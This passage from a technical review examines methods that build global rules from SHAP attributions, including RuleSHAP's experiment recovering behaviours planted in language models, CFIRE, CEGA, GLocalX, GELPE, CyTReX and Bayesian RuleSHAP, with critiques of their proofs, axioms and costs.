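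An extracted rule counts as an exact match if it has the right output, the right features and equivalent thresholds. A feature with an equivalent meaning also counts. If the first exact match is in position r on the list, its reciprocal rank is 1/r. The mean reciprocal rank at 1 (MRR@1) gives credit only for first place, so it is simply the share of triggers whose exact rule tops the list. With 14 pairs and five models, there are 70 chances to succeed:

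| Trigger | Chances | RuleFit, rule ranked first | RuleSHAP, rule ranked first | RuleFit MRR@1 | RuleSHAP MRR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | 15 | 6 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Conjunction | 25 | 8 | 18 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Third set | 30 | 8 | 12 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| All | 70 | 22 | 40 | 0.314 | 0.571 |

A single decision tree recovered none of the 14 triggers in any model. RuleSHAP did better than RuleFit overall on each of the five models, and its largest gain was on conjunctions. Sovrano reports a p-value of 0.003 for the difference in first places. That p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the 70 results are not independent. The same 14 pairs recur in every model, and several pairs share a trigger.

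RuleSHAP did worse than RuleFit in some categories. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it found only one of the three one-condition rules, while RuleFit found two. On Llama 3.1 8B, RuleSHAP found one of the six rules in the third set, while RuleFit found two.

The results for the third set also provide little evidence about triggers with gaps, such as "1, 3 or 5". Each condition in a tree-based rule allows a single range of values, so no one rule can express such a trigger. Some of the six pairs have triggers without gaps. For instance, the trigger for long explanations is the same conjunction as in the second set. RuleSHAP clearly succeeded with this conjunction on GPT-4o, ranking it first with a weight of about 2,006, compared with 111 for the next rule.

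Some planted rules may have been hard to find because the models barely followed the instructions. The distance correlation between interdisciplinarity and text difficulty, which measures how strongly the two are related on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.06 to 0.85 depending on the model.

### Where the improvement comes from

RuleSHAP's advantage is much smaller if we leave out the scores that the language models gave as judges. These scores account for eight of the 14 pairs. On the other six, RuleSHAP ranked the exact rule first in 22 of 30 cases and RuleFit in 17. That is an improvement of 29 per cent, compared with 82 per cent on all 14 pairs. Sovrano treats the judges' scores as supplementary and correctly says that his conclusion holds without them, but they account for 13 of RuleSHAP's 18 additional first places.

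He also measured functional fidelity, which is how closely the topics an extracted rule covers match those that set off the trigger. He scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The median MCC was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit with the top rule, and 0.83 and 0.82 with the top ten. RuleFit's best rules therefore pick out nearly the same topics as RuleSHAP's, even when their conditions are not an exact match. RuleSHAP mainly improves the chance that the top rule has exactly the right conditions.

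Exact conditions matter to an auditor who wants to know what triggers a behaviour, but one who only needs to flag the affected topics would gain little from them.

The output is also still long, at 943 to 2,316 rules per language model, or an average of about 67 to 165 for each trigger–output pair. RuleSHAP returned 12 per cent fewer rules than RuleFit in total, but still far too many to read. Readers have to rely on the ranking, so it helps to rank the right rule first, especially when its weight is as far above the rest as in the GPT-4o example.

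Sovrano also removed each use of SHAP in turn. The counts below add up the results for the five models:

| Method | Exact rule ranked first, of 70 | Total rules |
|---|---|---|
| RuleFit | 22 | 8,857 |
| RuleFit with XGBoost trees | 13 | 13,660 |
| RuleSHAP with SHAP only in the LASSO step | 13 | 9,319 |
| RuleSHAP with SHAP only in the trees | 33 | 10,379 |
| RuleSHAP | 40 | 7,757 |

Most of the improvement comes from using SHAP to choose features for the trees. The weighted LASSO adds no first places on its own, but with SHAP-guided trees it adds seven and removes a quarter of the rules.

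But part of this improvement may come from fixing a weakness caused by XGBoost's settings. Sovrano describes RuleFit with XGBoost as equivalent to RuleSHAP with equal feature weights. If so, each level of its trees had to use a feature picked at random from the 11, which would explain why it did worse than ordinary RuleFit. A fairer comparison would also let XGBoost choose the best feature at every split.

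The experiment also does not show that the improvement depends on Shapley values, because no run replaces SHAP with another importance measure. XGBoost accepts any set of weights. *Demo for using feature weight to change column sampling* gives ten features of pure noise arbitrary weights from 0 to 9. The feature with weight 0 never appears in the trees, and the one with weight 9 appears most often. Good weights from any source could therefore steer RuleSHAP's trees.

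One candidate for such a comparison is LOCO (leave one covariate out), which measures how much worse predictions become without a given feature. *Feature Importance* (2023) finds that correlation between features distorts both LOCO and Shapley values. It also questions whether importance should be additive when features interact, and asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 would mean. RuleSHAP doesn't need the scores to have a clear unit, because it uses only their relative sizes. This also makes the axioms less important here, since another measure with similar relative sizes would steer the trees in the same way.

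The SHAP rankings do not fully explain the results either. Commonality is the only relevant feature for the one-condition triggers. SHAP ranked it second on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which might explain why RuleSHAP lost a rule on that model. On the two Llama models, SHAP never ranked it in the top three, yet RuleSHAP found four of the six rules and RuleFit found only one. If SHAP helped by singling out the right feature, we would expect it to help more on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the Llama models.

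### Rules for unmodified models

Sovrano also applied RuleSHAP to the models' ordinary answers, without planted instructions. The main patterns included more readable explanations of common topics by GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and less readable explanations of controversial topics by the last two models. Because this setting has no known correct answer, he checked whether rules extracted from some of Llama 3.1 8B's topics also held for the others. Over five random splits, a rule's effect had the same direction on the new topics 97 per cent of the time, averaged over four outputs.

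This suggests that the patterns don't just reflect the particular topics. But the test is lenient, because a rule passes if it correctly predicts an increase or a decrease, even if the size of the effect or a threshold is wrong.

He then used some of the rules to decide when to intervene. One rule covered 173 topics with a density rating of at least 4, commonality of at most 2, negativity of 5 and neutrality of at most 3. He told Llama 3.1 8B to write objectively about these topics, and the average subjectivity score fell from 0.53 to 0.15. Telling the model to write simply had a similar effect on the readability of its text about other groups of topics.

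These results show that the instructions work on the selected topics, but the same instructions might work equally well on randomly chosen topics, so the results do not establish that the rules identify what causes the subjective or difficult writing. Sovrano says that the rules are hypotheses for an auditor to test by making targeted changes to the input, and should not be treated as causal mechanisms. His later paper with two co-authors, *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (2026), describes the rules from most existing methods as "ungrounded symbolic surrogates". It tries to connect rules to neurons inside the model, whereas RuleSHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

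### What the proof about feature sampling guarantees

Sovrano gives a proof sketch for each of the two uses of SHAP. He presents the sketches as reasons to expect an improvement under certain conditions, not as unconditional guarantees.

The sketch about the trees concerns a path that draws a feature at each of L levels. If q is the total weight of the relevant features, the probability that at least one of them appears on the path is

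1 − (1 − q)^L

With equal weights, q is r/d, where r is the number of relevant features and d is the total number of features. If SHAP gives the relevant features a combined weight above r/d, the probability increases. With two relevant features out of 11 and five levels, the probability is 63 per cent for equal weights and 97 per cent if SHAP raises q to 0.5.

The calculation is correct for any weights and uses none of the Shapley axioms. It also assumes that SHAP favours the relevant features, which the axioms do not guarantee. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) points out that Shapley values can give irrelevant features a nonzero importance, and any weight on an irrelevant feature reduces q.

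A conjunction also needs all its features to appear, while the proof covers the appearance of at least one. Suppose A has a weight of 0.97, B has 0.01, and the nine ignored features share the remaining 0.02. The condition in the proof holds because q is 0.98. But SHAP makes the rule "A and B" harder to find here, because the probability that both features appear in five draws is 4.9 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for equal weights.

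A relevant feature with a weight of 0 can never appear in a rule. Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a feature can have an aggregate SHAP value of 0 even though the output depends on it. Their constructed example is unlikely to occur by accident, but it shows that the Shapley axioms do not rule this out. They also prove that it cannot happen if the data's distribution covers the whole space of feature values. Sovrano's topics, however, cover at most 0.02 per cent of the possible combinations of ratings. Shuffling each column before computing the SHAP values, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend, would provide more combinations, but their outputs would still have to come from the nearest real topics.

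### What the proof about LASSO guarantees

The other proof sketch compares RuleSHAP's weighted LASSO with the adaptive LASSO, which Zou (2006) introduced in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*. Zou proved that ordinary LASSO can fail to select the right terms, however much data there is, if the irrelevant terms are correlated with the relevant ones in certain ways. The adaptive LASSO first roughly estimates each term's coefficient, for instance by ordinary regression, and then gives terms with small estimates a larger penalty. As the amount of data grows, the penalty factor goes to infinity for terms whose true coefficient is 0 and approaches a finite value for the others. With a suitable overall penalty, the method then selects exactly the right terms with probability approaching 1.

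Sovrano proposes replacing the rough estimates with SHAP weights. He lists the assumptions this requires and states that they fail if the SHAP weights are misleading. There are reasons to doubt these assumptions even when SHAP ranks the features perfectly.

Zou's method uses a separate estimate for each term, but RuleSHAP's weights describe features, which many rules share. In the running model, the rules "A and B", "A and not B" and "A or B" all have an average SHAP weight of 0.5. They therefore have the same penalty factor, even with more data, although only "A and B" is the model's rule. If ε is fixed, the factor for an unnecessary rule also cannot go to infinity, because it never exceeds 1/ε.

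Zou also assumes that no term is an exact combination of the others. Rules from trees break this assumption, since the rule "A" equals "A and B" plus "A and not B". Even in a single tree, the rules for the end nodes always add up to 1, because every input reaches exactly one end node. LASSO may then have no single correct set of rules to select.

Another difficulty is that Sovrano sets the overall penalty by trying 100 values and keeping the one that gives the best predictions on held-out data. Zou cites a proof that, for ordinary LASSO, the penalty that predicts best leads to inconsistent selection and keeps many irrelevant terms. RuleSHAP's lists of hundreds or thousands of rules suggest that the weighted version may have a similar problem, although some of these rules may describe real patterns in the models' behaviour.

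The weighted penalty may still be useful, since it removed a quarter of the rules and improved the ranking in the experiment. The evidence for it comes from that experiment, not from Zou's theorem.

### Which axioms carry over to the rules

RuleSHAP does not preserve the efficiency property of Shapley values, because its penalty shrinks the weight of the rule "A and B". When A and B are both true, the SHAP values of the model in the running example add up to 7.5. With the mean-squared-error version used earlier for RuleFit and the same base penalty of 0.375, a SHAP weight of 0.5 for each feature doubles the effective penalty to 0.75. The best fit then has a constant of 0.5 and a rule weight of 8, so its output is 8.5, which is 6 above the average of 2.5 rather than 7.5 above it.

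Even if the rule had its full weight of 10, efficiency would not hold, because RuleSHAP gives the weight to the rule as a whole and does not divide it between A and B. The weight also differs from the difference of 7.5 that SHAP divides. An analyst could compute new SHAP values for the finished rules. *Computing SHAP values for rule ensembles* describes how to do this with pre, an R package that fits such models, and Bayesian RuleSHAP uses the same kind of calculation. The new SHAP values would satisfy efficiency for the rule ensemble, but not for the language model it imitates.

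Additivity also fails, because using LASSO to fit rules to the sum of two outputs does not generally give the sum of the two fitted ensembles. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds that methods that explain a model by selecting its best set of features have properties similar to the symmetry and dummy axioms, but apparently none similar to efficiency or additivity. These properties are not enough to single out one method.

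Weak forms of the dummy and symmetry axioms carry over to RuleSHAP. If a feature's SHAP value is exactly 0 for every topic, its weight is 0, so the trees never use it and no rule contains it. Noise in the SHAP estimates can make the weight nonzero and let the feature into the rules. Two features with the same SHAP weight are equally likely to be selected at each tree level, but they can still play different roles in the final rules. One run might return "10 if A and B", and another the equivalent "10 if A, minus 10 if A and not B".

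The logical form of a rule does not come from SHAP. Aggregate SHAP is the same for A and B in the "and", "or", "exactly one" and additive models. Adding the standard deviation raises both scores to 3.75 in the "and" and "or" models and leaves them at 2.5 in the other two, but normalisation then gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each in all four. RuleSHAP therefore starts its search in the same way for each model.

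*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the Shapley value is conceptually limited for non-additive models, even when the features are independent. In an example it gives, every feature receives the same share of the output, regardless of the feature's value. Similarly, in the "exactly one" model, A and B have equal SHAP values on every input.

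Once the trees have drawn A and B, they still have to learn from the data which thresholds and combinations of conditions reduce the prediction error, just as they would if someone had guessed the two features. Whether the resulting "and" or "or" is correct therefore depends on how well the rules reproduce the model's outputs, including for feature combinations that are rare in the data.

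## Building global rules out of many local attributions

Sovrano's RuleSHAP averages the SHAP values before it searches for rules, so it starts from the same averages for the "and" and "or" models. But the values for individual inputs differ between the two models. Some methods use this difference by explaining many single predictions first, then combining the explanations into rules for the whole model. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, 2018) called this approach "local-first" and left open how to merge the explanations.

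### A threshold on the running example

A rule needs a list of features, and the usual way to get one from an attribution is a threshold. If we keep only the features whose absolute SHAP value is at least 2, the running model gives these results:

| Input | Output | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B | Features kept | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 10 | +3.75 | +3.75 | A and B | If A and B, then 10 |
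| A true, B false | 0 | +1.25 | −3.75 | B | If not B, then 0 |
| A false, B true | 0 | −3.75 | +1.25 | A | If not A, then 0 |
| A false, B false | 0 | −1.25 | −1.25 | None | None |

The three rules describe the model exactly. They cover the last input, which has no rule of its own, because "not A" and "not B" both apply to it. On the first three inputs, the features kept are also the logically relevant ones.

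The same threshold distinguishes "and" from "or". For the "or" model, it produces the rules "if A, then 10", "if B, then 10" and "if not A and not B, then 0", which again match the model exactly.

But the result depends on the threshold. Any threshold above 1.25 and up to 3.75 gives the same three rules. A lower threshold keeps both features on every input, which gives four longer rules that repeat the table. A higher threshold keeps no features.

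The rule also depends on the population. If B is true for 90 per cent of inputs, B's SHAP value when A and B both hold is only 0.75, so the rule drops B and becomes "if A, then 10". This is wrong whenever A is true and B is false.

### From feature sets to rules in CFIRE

CFIRE, the method that Müller and colleagues tested on 700 models, turns this idea into a full procedure for classifiers. It has four steps.

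1. A local explainer scores the features for many inputs, and a threshold reduces each explanation to a set of important features. CFIRE accepts any explainer that can indicate which features matter, including SHAP.
2. For each class, CFIRE looks for closed frequent sets. A set is frequent if enough of the explanations contain it. It is closed if adding any other feature would reduce that number.
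3. For each of these sets, CFIRE finds ranges of the features' values that fit inputs in the class and exclude inputs from other classes.
4. CFIRE keeps a small selection of the resulting rules that together cover the class.

In the running model, every explanation for an output of 10 contains both A and B. The set {A} is therefore frequent but not closed, so the method keeps only {A, B} and does not propose the rule "if A, then 10".

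The third step adds the ranges that Zhang and colleagues' interactions lack. If income appears in the explanations for many approved loan applicants, a method can find a boundary by comparing their incomes with those of rejected applicants.

Requiring sets to be frequent can leave parts of a model's behaviour without a rule. In the running example, an output of 0 has three equally common explanations: {A}, {B} and the empty set. If a set had to occur in at least half of a class's explanations to become a rule, there would be no rule for 0. A behaviour that affects few inputs can also be missed, even if SHAP explained each of those inputs correctly.

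Müller and colleagues also report compact rule sets, short running times and high F1 scores. The F1 score combines precision with recall, which is the share of a class's inputs that the rules find.

### Shapley properties after thresholding

Efficiency is the first property lost. When A is true and B is false, the base value of 2.5 and the two SHAP values add up to the output of 0. Without A's +1.25, the total is −1.25. The next step also discards the remaining numbers and keeps only the feature names.

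Additivity also fails. The running model is the sum of "10 if A" and "−10 if A and not B". On the same input, A's SHAP value is +5 in the first model and −3.75 in the second, so A passes the threshold in both. In their sum, A's value is only +1.25, which is below the threshold. An analyst therefore cannot explain the parts of a model separately and pool the feature sets.

Thresholding preserves symmetry, since two features with equal attributions either both pass or both fail, but rule selection may not. If one feature is an exact copy of another, conditional SHAP gives them equal credit and both pass, but a condition on either one is enough to separate the classes, so the method may keep only one.

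Thresholding SHAP values, as in Sovrano's RuleSHAP, preserves the dummy property better than the other Shapley properties, because a feature with a SHAP value of 0 on every input never passes a positive threshold. A threshold also removes small estimation errors, which an average of absolute values does not.

The converse does not hold, because a feature can have a SHAP value of 0 and still determine the output. In the two-feature tree of Létoffé and colleagues, the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. For the input (1, 1), the SHAP values are 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, so a threshold of 0.2 keeps only x₂. The threshold also keeps only x₂ for the input (0, 1), where the output is 1.5. Both inputs have x₂ = 1, so the method cannot produce a correct rule for either of them, even though the single condition x₁ = 1 is enough to determine the output for (1, 1).

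In these methods, the Shapley axioms contribute little to the accuracy of the rules, which comes from comparing candidate rules with the model's outputs. In *Explaining Predictions by Characteristic Rules*, Alkhatib, Boström and Vazirgiannis (2024) see being able to test rules against the model as their main advantage over scores. Anyone can apply a rule to new inputs and count how often it agrees with the model, but there is no generally accepted way to check whether an importance score is right.

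### Mining and merging in CEGA and GLocalX

CEGA, Alkhatib and colleagues' method, mines combinations of values instead of features. Each explanation becomes a list of items, such as "purpose = new car", and the class they support. CEGA divides continuous features into five ranges beforehand and drops scores below 0.01. It then runs Apriori, a standard algorithm for finding items that often occur together.

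Its rules normally run from the class to the conditions, as in "if the output is 10, then A and B". These are characteristic rules, which describe what members of a class have in common. The more familiar discriminative rules run from conditions to class. The confidence of a characteristic rule is supposed to be the share of the class that meets its conditions.

The published example shows that CEGA's confidence figures describe explanations, not applicants. For German loan applicants whom the model classifies as bad risks, CEGA gives "purpose = education" a confidence of 99.3 per cent and "purpose = new car" 98.7 per cent. Each loan in this dataset has only one purpose, so the two cannot both apply to nearly all bad risks. When the absence of an item supports one class, CEGA adds the item to the explanation for the other class, so an applicant who is not buying a car can still count as evidence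 that new cars indicate bad risks.

This step also loses the difference between "and" and "or". In both models, a true condition always has a positive SHAP value and a false one a negative value. If we code each condition as a single yes/no item, CEGA links A and B to an output of 10 on all four inputs. The rule "if 10, then A and B" therefore gets a confidence of 100 per cent in both models, even though in the "or" model the rule is false for two of the three inputs that give 10.

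GLocalX, which Setzu and co-authors published in 2021, starts from local rules, so it has no numerical scores to convert. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes it as aggregating similar local explanations hierarchically. Merging "if not A and B, then 0" with "if not A and not B, then 0" gives "if not A, then 0", which is shorter and just as accurate. But merging "if not A, then 0" and "if not B, then 0" into one conjunction that covers both would leave no conditions. The result would be "always 0", which is wrong when A and B both hold. Merging therefore has to stop before the rules lose too much accuracy for the brevity they gain.

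Alkhatib and colleagues compared both methods with Anchors on 20 datasets with two classes, using boosted trees as the models to explain. CEGA and GLocalX both started from Anchors rules. F1 here measures agreement with the model:

| Dataset | Anchors, F1 | Anchors, rules | GLocalX, F1 | GLocalX, rules | CEGA, F1 | CEGA, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.85 | 378 | 0.81 | 23 | 0.82 | 7 |
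| Blood transfusion | 0.91 | 15 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.86 | 4 |
| COMPAS | 0.73 | 168 | 0.74 | 78 | 0.67 | 10 |
| German credit | 0.58 | 39 | 0.43 | 25 | 0.72 | 6 |
| Spambase | 0.93 | 193 | 0.37 | 4 | 0.90 | 8 |

Across all 20 datasets, Anchors produced an average of about 147 rules, GLocalX 27 and CEGA 7.5. CEGA's fidelity did not differ significantly from that of Anchors, and both had significantly higher fidelity than GLocalX. On 12 of the datasets, GLocalX's rules covered fewer than half of the inputs. A competing method's developers ran this comparison, mostly using GLocalX's default settings.

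CEGA's own figures should also be read with caution. Its rules do not make predictions directly, so Alkhatib and colleagues combined them with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. The F1 scores measure the rules and this classifier together, but a reader sees only the rules. Müller and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.09 for CEGA on the blood transfusion data, compared with 0.86 in the table. The models differed, but a gap this large suggests that the score depends heavily on how the rules are used to make predictions.

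In a further test with SHAP as the explainer, characteristic rules had higher fidelity than discriminative rules, and there were fewer of them, about 12 per dataset compared with 110. The comparison slightly favours characteristic rules, because the researchers tuned the confidence threshold for those rules for fidelity but fixed the threshold for discriminative rules at 100 per cent.

### Local explainers that disagree

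All these methods depend on the choice of local explainer. In *From large language models to small logic programs*, Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024) examined how much that choice matters for text. They trained the language model BERT to classify text messages, comments, questions and tweets from nine datasets. They then applied seven local explainers, including SHAP, LIME and several that use gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

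One study compared explainers by averaging each word's scores over many texts. Most pairs showed little or no correlation, even on a simple task such as detecting spam. SHAP and LIME were uncorrelated, although both work by altering the input. Adding up the scores instead made the explainers appear to agree, but only because common words got high totals from all of them.

Agiollo and colleagues suggest that some explainers are unreliable, or that each picks out a different part of the model's reasoning. The second possibility fits how explainers are defined. A gradient measures the effect of a small change near the input, while a SHAP value measures a departure from an average, so both can be correct and still rank words differently.

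Their method, GELPE, builds rules from one explainer at a time. It takes the K words with the highest average scores for each class, adds pairs of these words that occur close together, and records in a table which of these words and pairs each text contains. It then trains a decision tree on this table to reproduce BERT's predictions, and each path through the tree becomes a rule. The rules form a small logic program in which each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. The attributions determine only which words and pairs the rules can use, and the tree determines how the rules combine them, so GELPE is more like the steering in Sovrano's RuleSHAP than like CFIRE.

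The table gives the lowest and highest fidelity among the seven explainers, in per cent:

| Dataset | Lowest, K = 50 | Highest, K = 50 | Lowest, K = 250 | Highest, K = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages (spam) | 86.2 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 91.6 |
| YouTube comments (spam) | 43.2 | 88.0 | 70.0 | 92.8 |
| Tweets, Baltimore protests | 90.2 | 95.7 | 92.5 | 95.1 |
| Tweets, 2016 US election | 58.9 | 73.6 | 69.1 | 76.8 |
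| Tweets, Hurricane Sandy | 38.6 | 61.2 | 57.2 | 62.6 |

On the YouTube comments with K = 50, SHAP led to the lowest fidelity and LIME to the highest, but on the Baltimore tweets SHAP led to the highest. A larger vocabulary usually narrows the gap because the word lists overlap more and the tree can leave out useless words.

The high figures for text messages mean little, because about 87 per cent of the messages in that collection are legitimate. A program that always answers "legitimate" would agree with an accurate classifier about as often as most of these programs do.

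Disagreement between explainers affects the length of the rules even more than their fidelity. For the election tweets with K = 250, the SHAP program has 16 rules with about four conditions each and a fidelity of 70.5 per cent. The program from the simplest gradient method has 369 rules with about 18 conditions each and a fidelity of 76.8 per cent. Two auditors using different explainers would therefore get very different accounts of the same model.

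Explainers can be chosen by fidelity, and CFIRE can try several and pick one for each model. This is sensible if the aim is an accurate rule set, but it does not show that the chosen explainer's attributions are correct, because a word list can be useful to a decision tree even if its scores are wrong. The best explainer also varies by dataset. With CEGA, LIME gave 95 per cent accuracy on a chess dataset where SHAP gave 70, while on a dataset of phishing websites LIME gave 77 and SHAP 92.

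### Scoring agreement instead of combining

An analyst can also keep both explanations and measure how well they agree. Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu (2026), in *CyTReX*, do this for alerts about possible attacks on the networks that control solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. A classifier names the likely attack, SHAP scores the features of the network traffic, and a surrogate supplies rules. If the rules use k different features, the system compares them with the k features that SHAP ranks highest:

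S = 0.45 · O + 0.10 · D + 0.45 · C

O is the overlap between the two lists, D is the agreement on whether features raise or lower the score, and C is how fully SHAP's list covers the features in the rules. Because the lists are equally long, O and C measure nearly the same thing. Popoola and colleagues call S the Rule-SHAP consistency score, but it is unrelated to the two methods named RuleSHAP.

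CyTReX also computes a quality score Q for the rules, of which 65 per cent is the surrogate's fidelity and 35 per cent reflects the number of rules. It then adjusts the classifier's confidence:

new confidence = old confidence · (0.5 + 0.5 · V), where V is the larger of S and 0.5 · Q

Full agreement leaves the classifier's confidence unchanged. If the two explanations have nothing in common but Q is 1, the confidence falls to 75 per cent of its original value, and it can never fall below half of that value.

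Rules can be wrong even when S is high. Suppose the running model also has several features that it ignores, and a faulty surrogate returns "if A or B, then 10". When both conditions hold, the surrogate uses the same two features as SHAP, in the same direction, so S is 1. Yet the rule is wrong on half of all inputs. S compares lists of features, so it cannot detect that the rule wrongly joins the conditions with "or".

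The two explanations can also be wrong in the same way. Conditional SHAP and a surrogate can each attribute influence to race in a model that doesn't use it, and their agreement then reflects correlations in the data rather than the inputs the model uses. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the two methods were independent, but they usually draw on the same model outputs and the same sample.

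Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. For the input (1, 1) in the two-feature tree, the rule is "if x₁ = 1, then 1", while SHAP ranks x₂ first. Both are correct, but the lists have no feature in common, so S is at most 0.1. A low score is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it is not evidence of a fault in the classifier.

Popoola and colleagues do not report any values of S or test whether low values predict wrong alerts. They did have a small language model rank possible attacks from the evidence. Its first choice was correct for four of six attacks when it received the classifier's result without SHAP values or rules. When they added the SHAP values and rules, it chose "cold restart" for five attacks and was correct for two of the six. With only one result per attack, chance may explain part of the drop.

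## Fitting a rule model first and computing its Shapley values exactly

When rules and SHAP values come from separate procedures, they may disagree only because the rules approximate the model poorly. An analyst can eliminate this cause by using a rule ensemble as the model and computing SHAP values from its rules, so that both explanations describe the same function. Spadaccini and colleagues' Bayesian RuleSHAP does this and also gives each SHAP value a margin of error. It is designed to find risk factors in medical data, so its ensemble predicts a health outcome rather than the output of another model.

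### From rules to features

Because SHAP values are additive, a feature's SHAP value in the ensemble is the sum of its SHAP values in the separate terms. The constant contributes nothing, and the formula for linear models given earlier covers the linear terms. A feature has a SHAP value of 0 in any rule that doesn't use it, so the calculation for each rule involves only a few features.

Unlike RuleFit's importance scores, the SHAP values don't depend on which of several equivalent rule sets the ensemble contains. Spadaccini and colleagues give an example where RuleFit's scores are misleading. The rule "x₂ < 3 and x₃ ≥ 0" has a weight of 1, and both features follow a standard normal distribution. The condition on x₂ is almost always true, so the rule is nearly the same as "x₃ ≥ 0". RuleFit still divides the rule's importance equally, giving each feature 0.25 when both conditions hold. The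 SHAP values are about 0.001 for x₂ and 0.5 for x₃.

### The formula for one rule

Bayesian RuleSHAP uses the marginal game, in which the absent features take their values from a random row of the data. We can therefore compare the input x with one row t at a time and average the results. Let g be the number of the rule's conditions that x meets and t does not, and h the number that t meets and x does not. For a rule of weight 1, row t then contributes

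(g − 1)! h! / (g + h)! to each feature whose condition only x meets, and

−g! (h − 1)! / (g + h)! to each feature whose condition only t meets.

A feature gets 0 if x and t both meet its conditions. If x and t both fail the same condition, every feature gets 0 for that row, because no mixture of x and t can satisfy the rule. A feature's SHAP value is its average contribution over all rows, multiplied by the rule's weight. Spadaccini and colleagues write the formula in an equivalent form with a binomial coefficient.

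The factorials come from replacing the values in row t with those of x, one feature at a time in random order. The rule holds only while all g features have their values from x and all h features still have theirs from t. The upper expression is the probability that replacing a given feature's value makes the rule start to hold, and the lower one, without its minus sign, is the probability that it makes the rule stop holding.

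In the running example, the data consist of four equally common rows. The table shows their contributions for two inputs:

| Row t | A, when A and B are true | B, when A and B are true | A, when only A is true | B, when only A is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| A true, B false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A false, B true | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A false, B false | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
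| Average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| SHAP value (average × 10) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 | −3.75 |

These SHAP values match the ones calculated directly. A similar formula gives interaction values, and for the input with both conditions true, it gives the same +2.5 found earlier.

### Cost compared with TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes exact Shapley values for decision trees. It tracks the proportion of feature sets that lead to each leaf, without listing the sets. Its running time is proportional to T · L · D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves each and a depth of six, this product is about 230,000, however many features the data have.

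TreeSHAP has two versions, which compute Shapley values for different games. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) explains that the path-dependent version uses a game that depends on the trained trees. The interventional version estimates the marginal game from a background sample, so it depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different attributions whenever features are correlated.

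Spadaccini and colleagues' formula for rules gives the same values as interventional TreeSHAP. An analyst could therefore convert each rule into a small tree and run TreeSHAP on it instead. But a rule with D conditions needs a tree with D + 1 end nodes, and they calculate that running TreeSHAP on that tree takes D + 1 times as long as using their formula. Since they allow at most three conditions per rule, their formula is at most four times as fast. For whole trees, the two methods take the same amount of time.

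Interventional TreeSHAP is much slower with a large background sample. According to *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025), the SHAP software limits it to 100 background rows. The paper's algorithm, WOODELF, avoids comparing every input with every background row, so its running time grows with the number of inputs plus the number of rows, rather than their product. A similar shortcut would work for short rules. A rule with three conditions has only eight possible patterns of met and unmet conditions, so a program could count the rows with each pattern once and reuse the counts.

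Shapley values can also be computed exactly for tree models, so exact computation is not a special advantage of rule ensembles. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) uses additivity to show that a forest's Shapley values are the average of its trees' values. *Interventional SHAP Values and Interaction Values for Piecewise Linear Regression Trees* extends the interventional TreeSHAP algorithm to trees whose leaves contain linear functions. The main reason to use Bayesian RuleSHAP is its treatment of uncertainty.

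### HorseRule and separate shrinkage

Bayesian RuleSHAP builds on HorseRule, Nalenz and Villani's Bayesian version of RuleFit. RuleFit returns a single set of weights, whereas a Bayesian method starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, called the prior, and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution.

HorseRule uses a horseshoe prior, in which every weight has a normal distribution centred on 0. The spread of that distribution is the product of a global scale, shared by all terms, and a local scale for each term. A small global scale pulls all the weights towards 0, while a large local scale lets an individual weight escape. For a rule with support s and m conditions, the typical size of the local scale is, by default,

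2 · min(s, 1 − s) / m²

In the running example, this is 1 for the rule "A" and 0.125 for "A and B", so the prior favours short rules that split the data evenly. It still gives large weights enough probability that a longer rule can stay in the model if the evidence for it is strong.

Spadaccini and colleagues found that HorseRule shrinks linear terms too much and replaces them with rules, even when the true effect is a straight line. They think this happens because the rules and linear terms share a global scale, so the strong shrinkage needed for thousands of useless rules also affects the linear terms. Bayesian RuleSHAP adds separate scales for the rules and the linear terms, so useless rules no longer cause the linear terms to shrink too much.

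Linear terms matter for inference because, unlike rules, they don't have to be derived from the data by an algorithm. A linear term also applies to every case, so all the data help to estimate it, while a rule may apply to only a handful of cases.

### Adding noise to the rules

Finding rules and weighting them on the same data leads to overconfidence, so Nalenz and Villani tried using half the data for each task. On data about 506 areas of Boston, the typical error in predicted house prices rose by about 25 per cent. On 4,177 cases of abalone, a shellfish, the split made almost no difference. Splitting the data therefore reduces accuracy mainly when there are few cases.

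Bayesian RuleSHAP uses all the data for both tasks but adds noise when it generates the rules:

1. It fits a linear model and keeps the residuals, which are the parts of the outcomes that the linear model does not explain.
2. It fits a random forest to the residuals. For each case, it records the average prediction of the trees that did not use that case, and it estimates how large the errors usually are.
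3. It fits a new forest, giving each tree artificial outcomes drawn at random around those predictions.

A pattern that depends on the chance outcomes of a few cases is less likely to survive this procedure. In one simulated dataset, rules from an ordinary forest produced false effects for a feature that was pure noise, while rules from the noisy forest did not.

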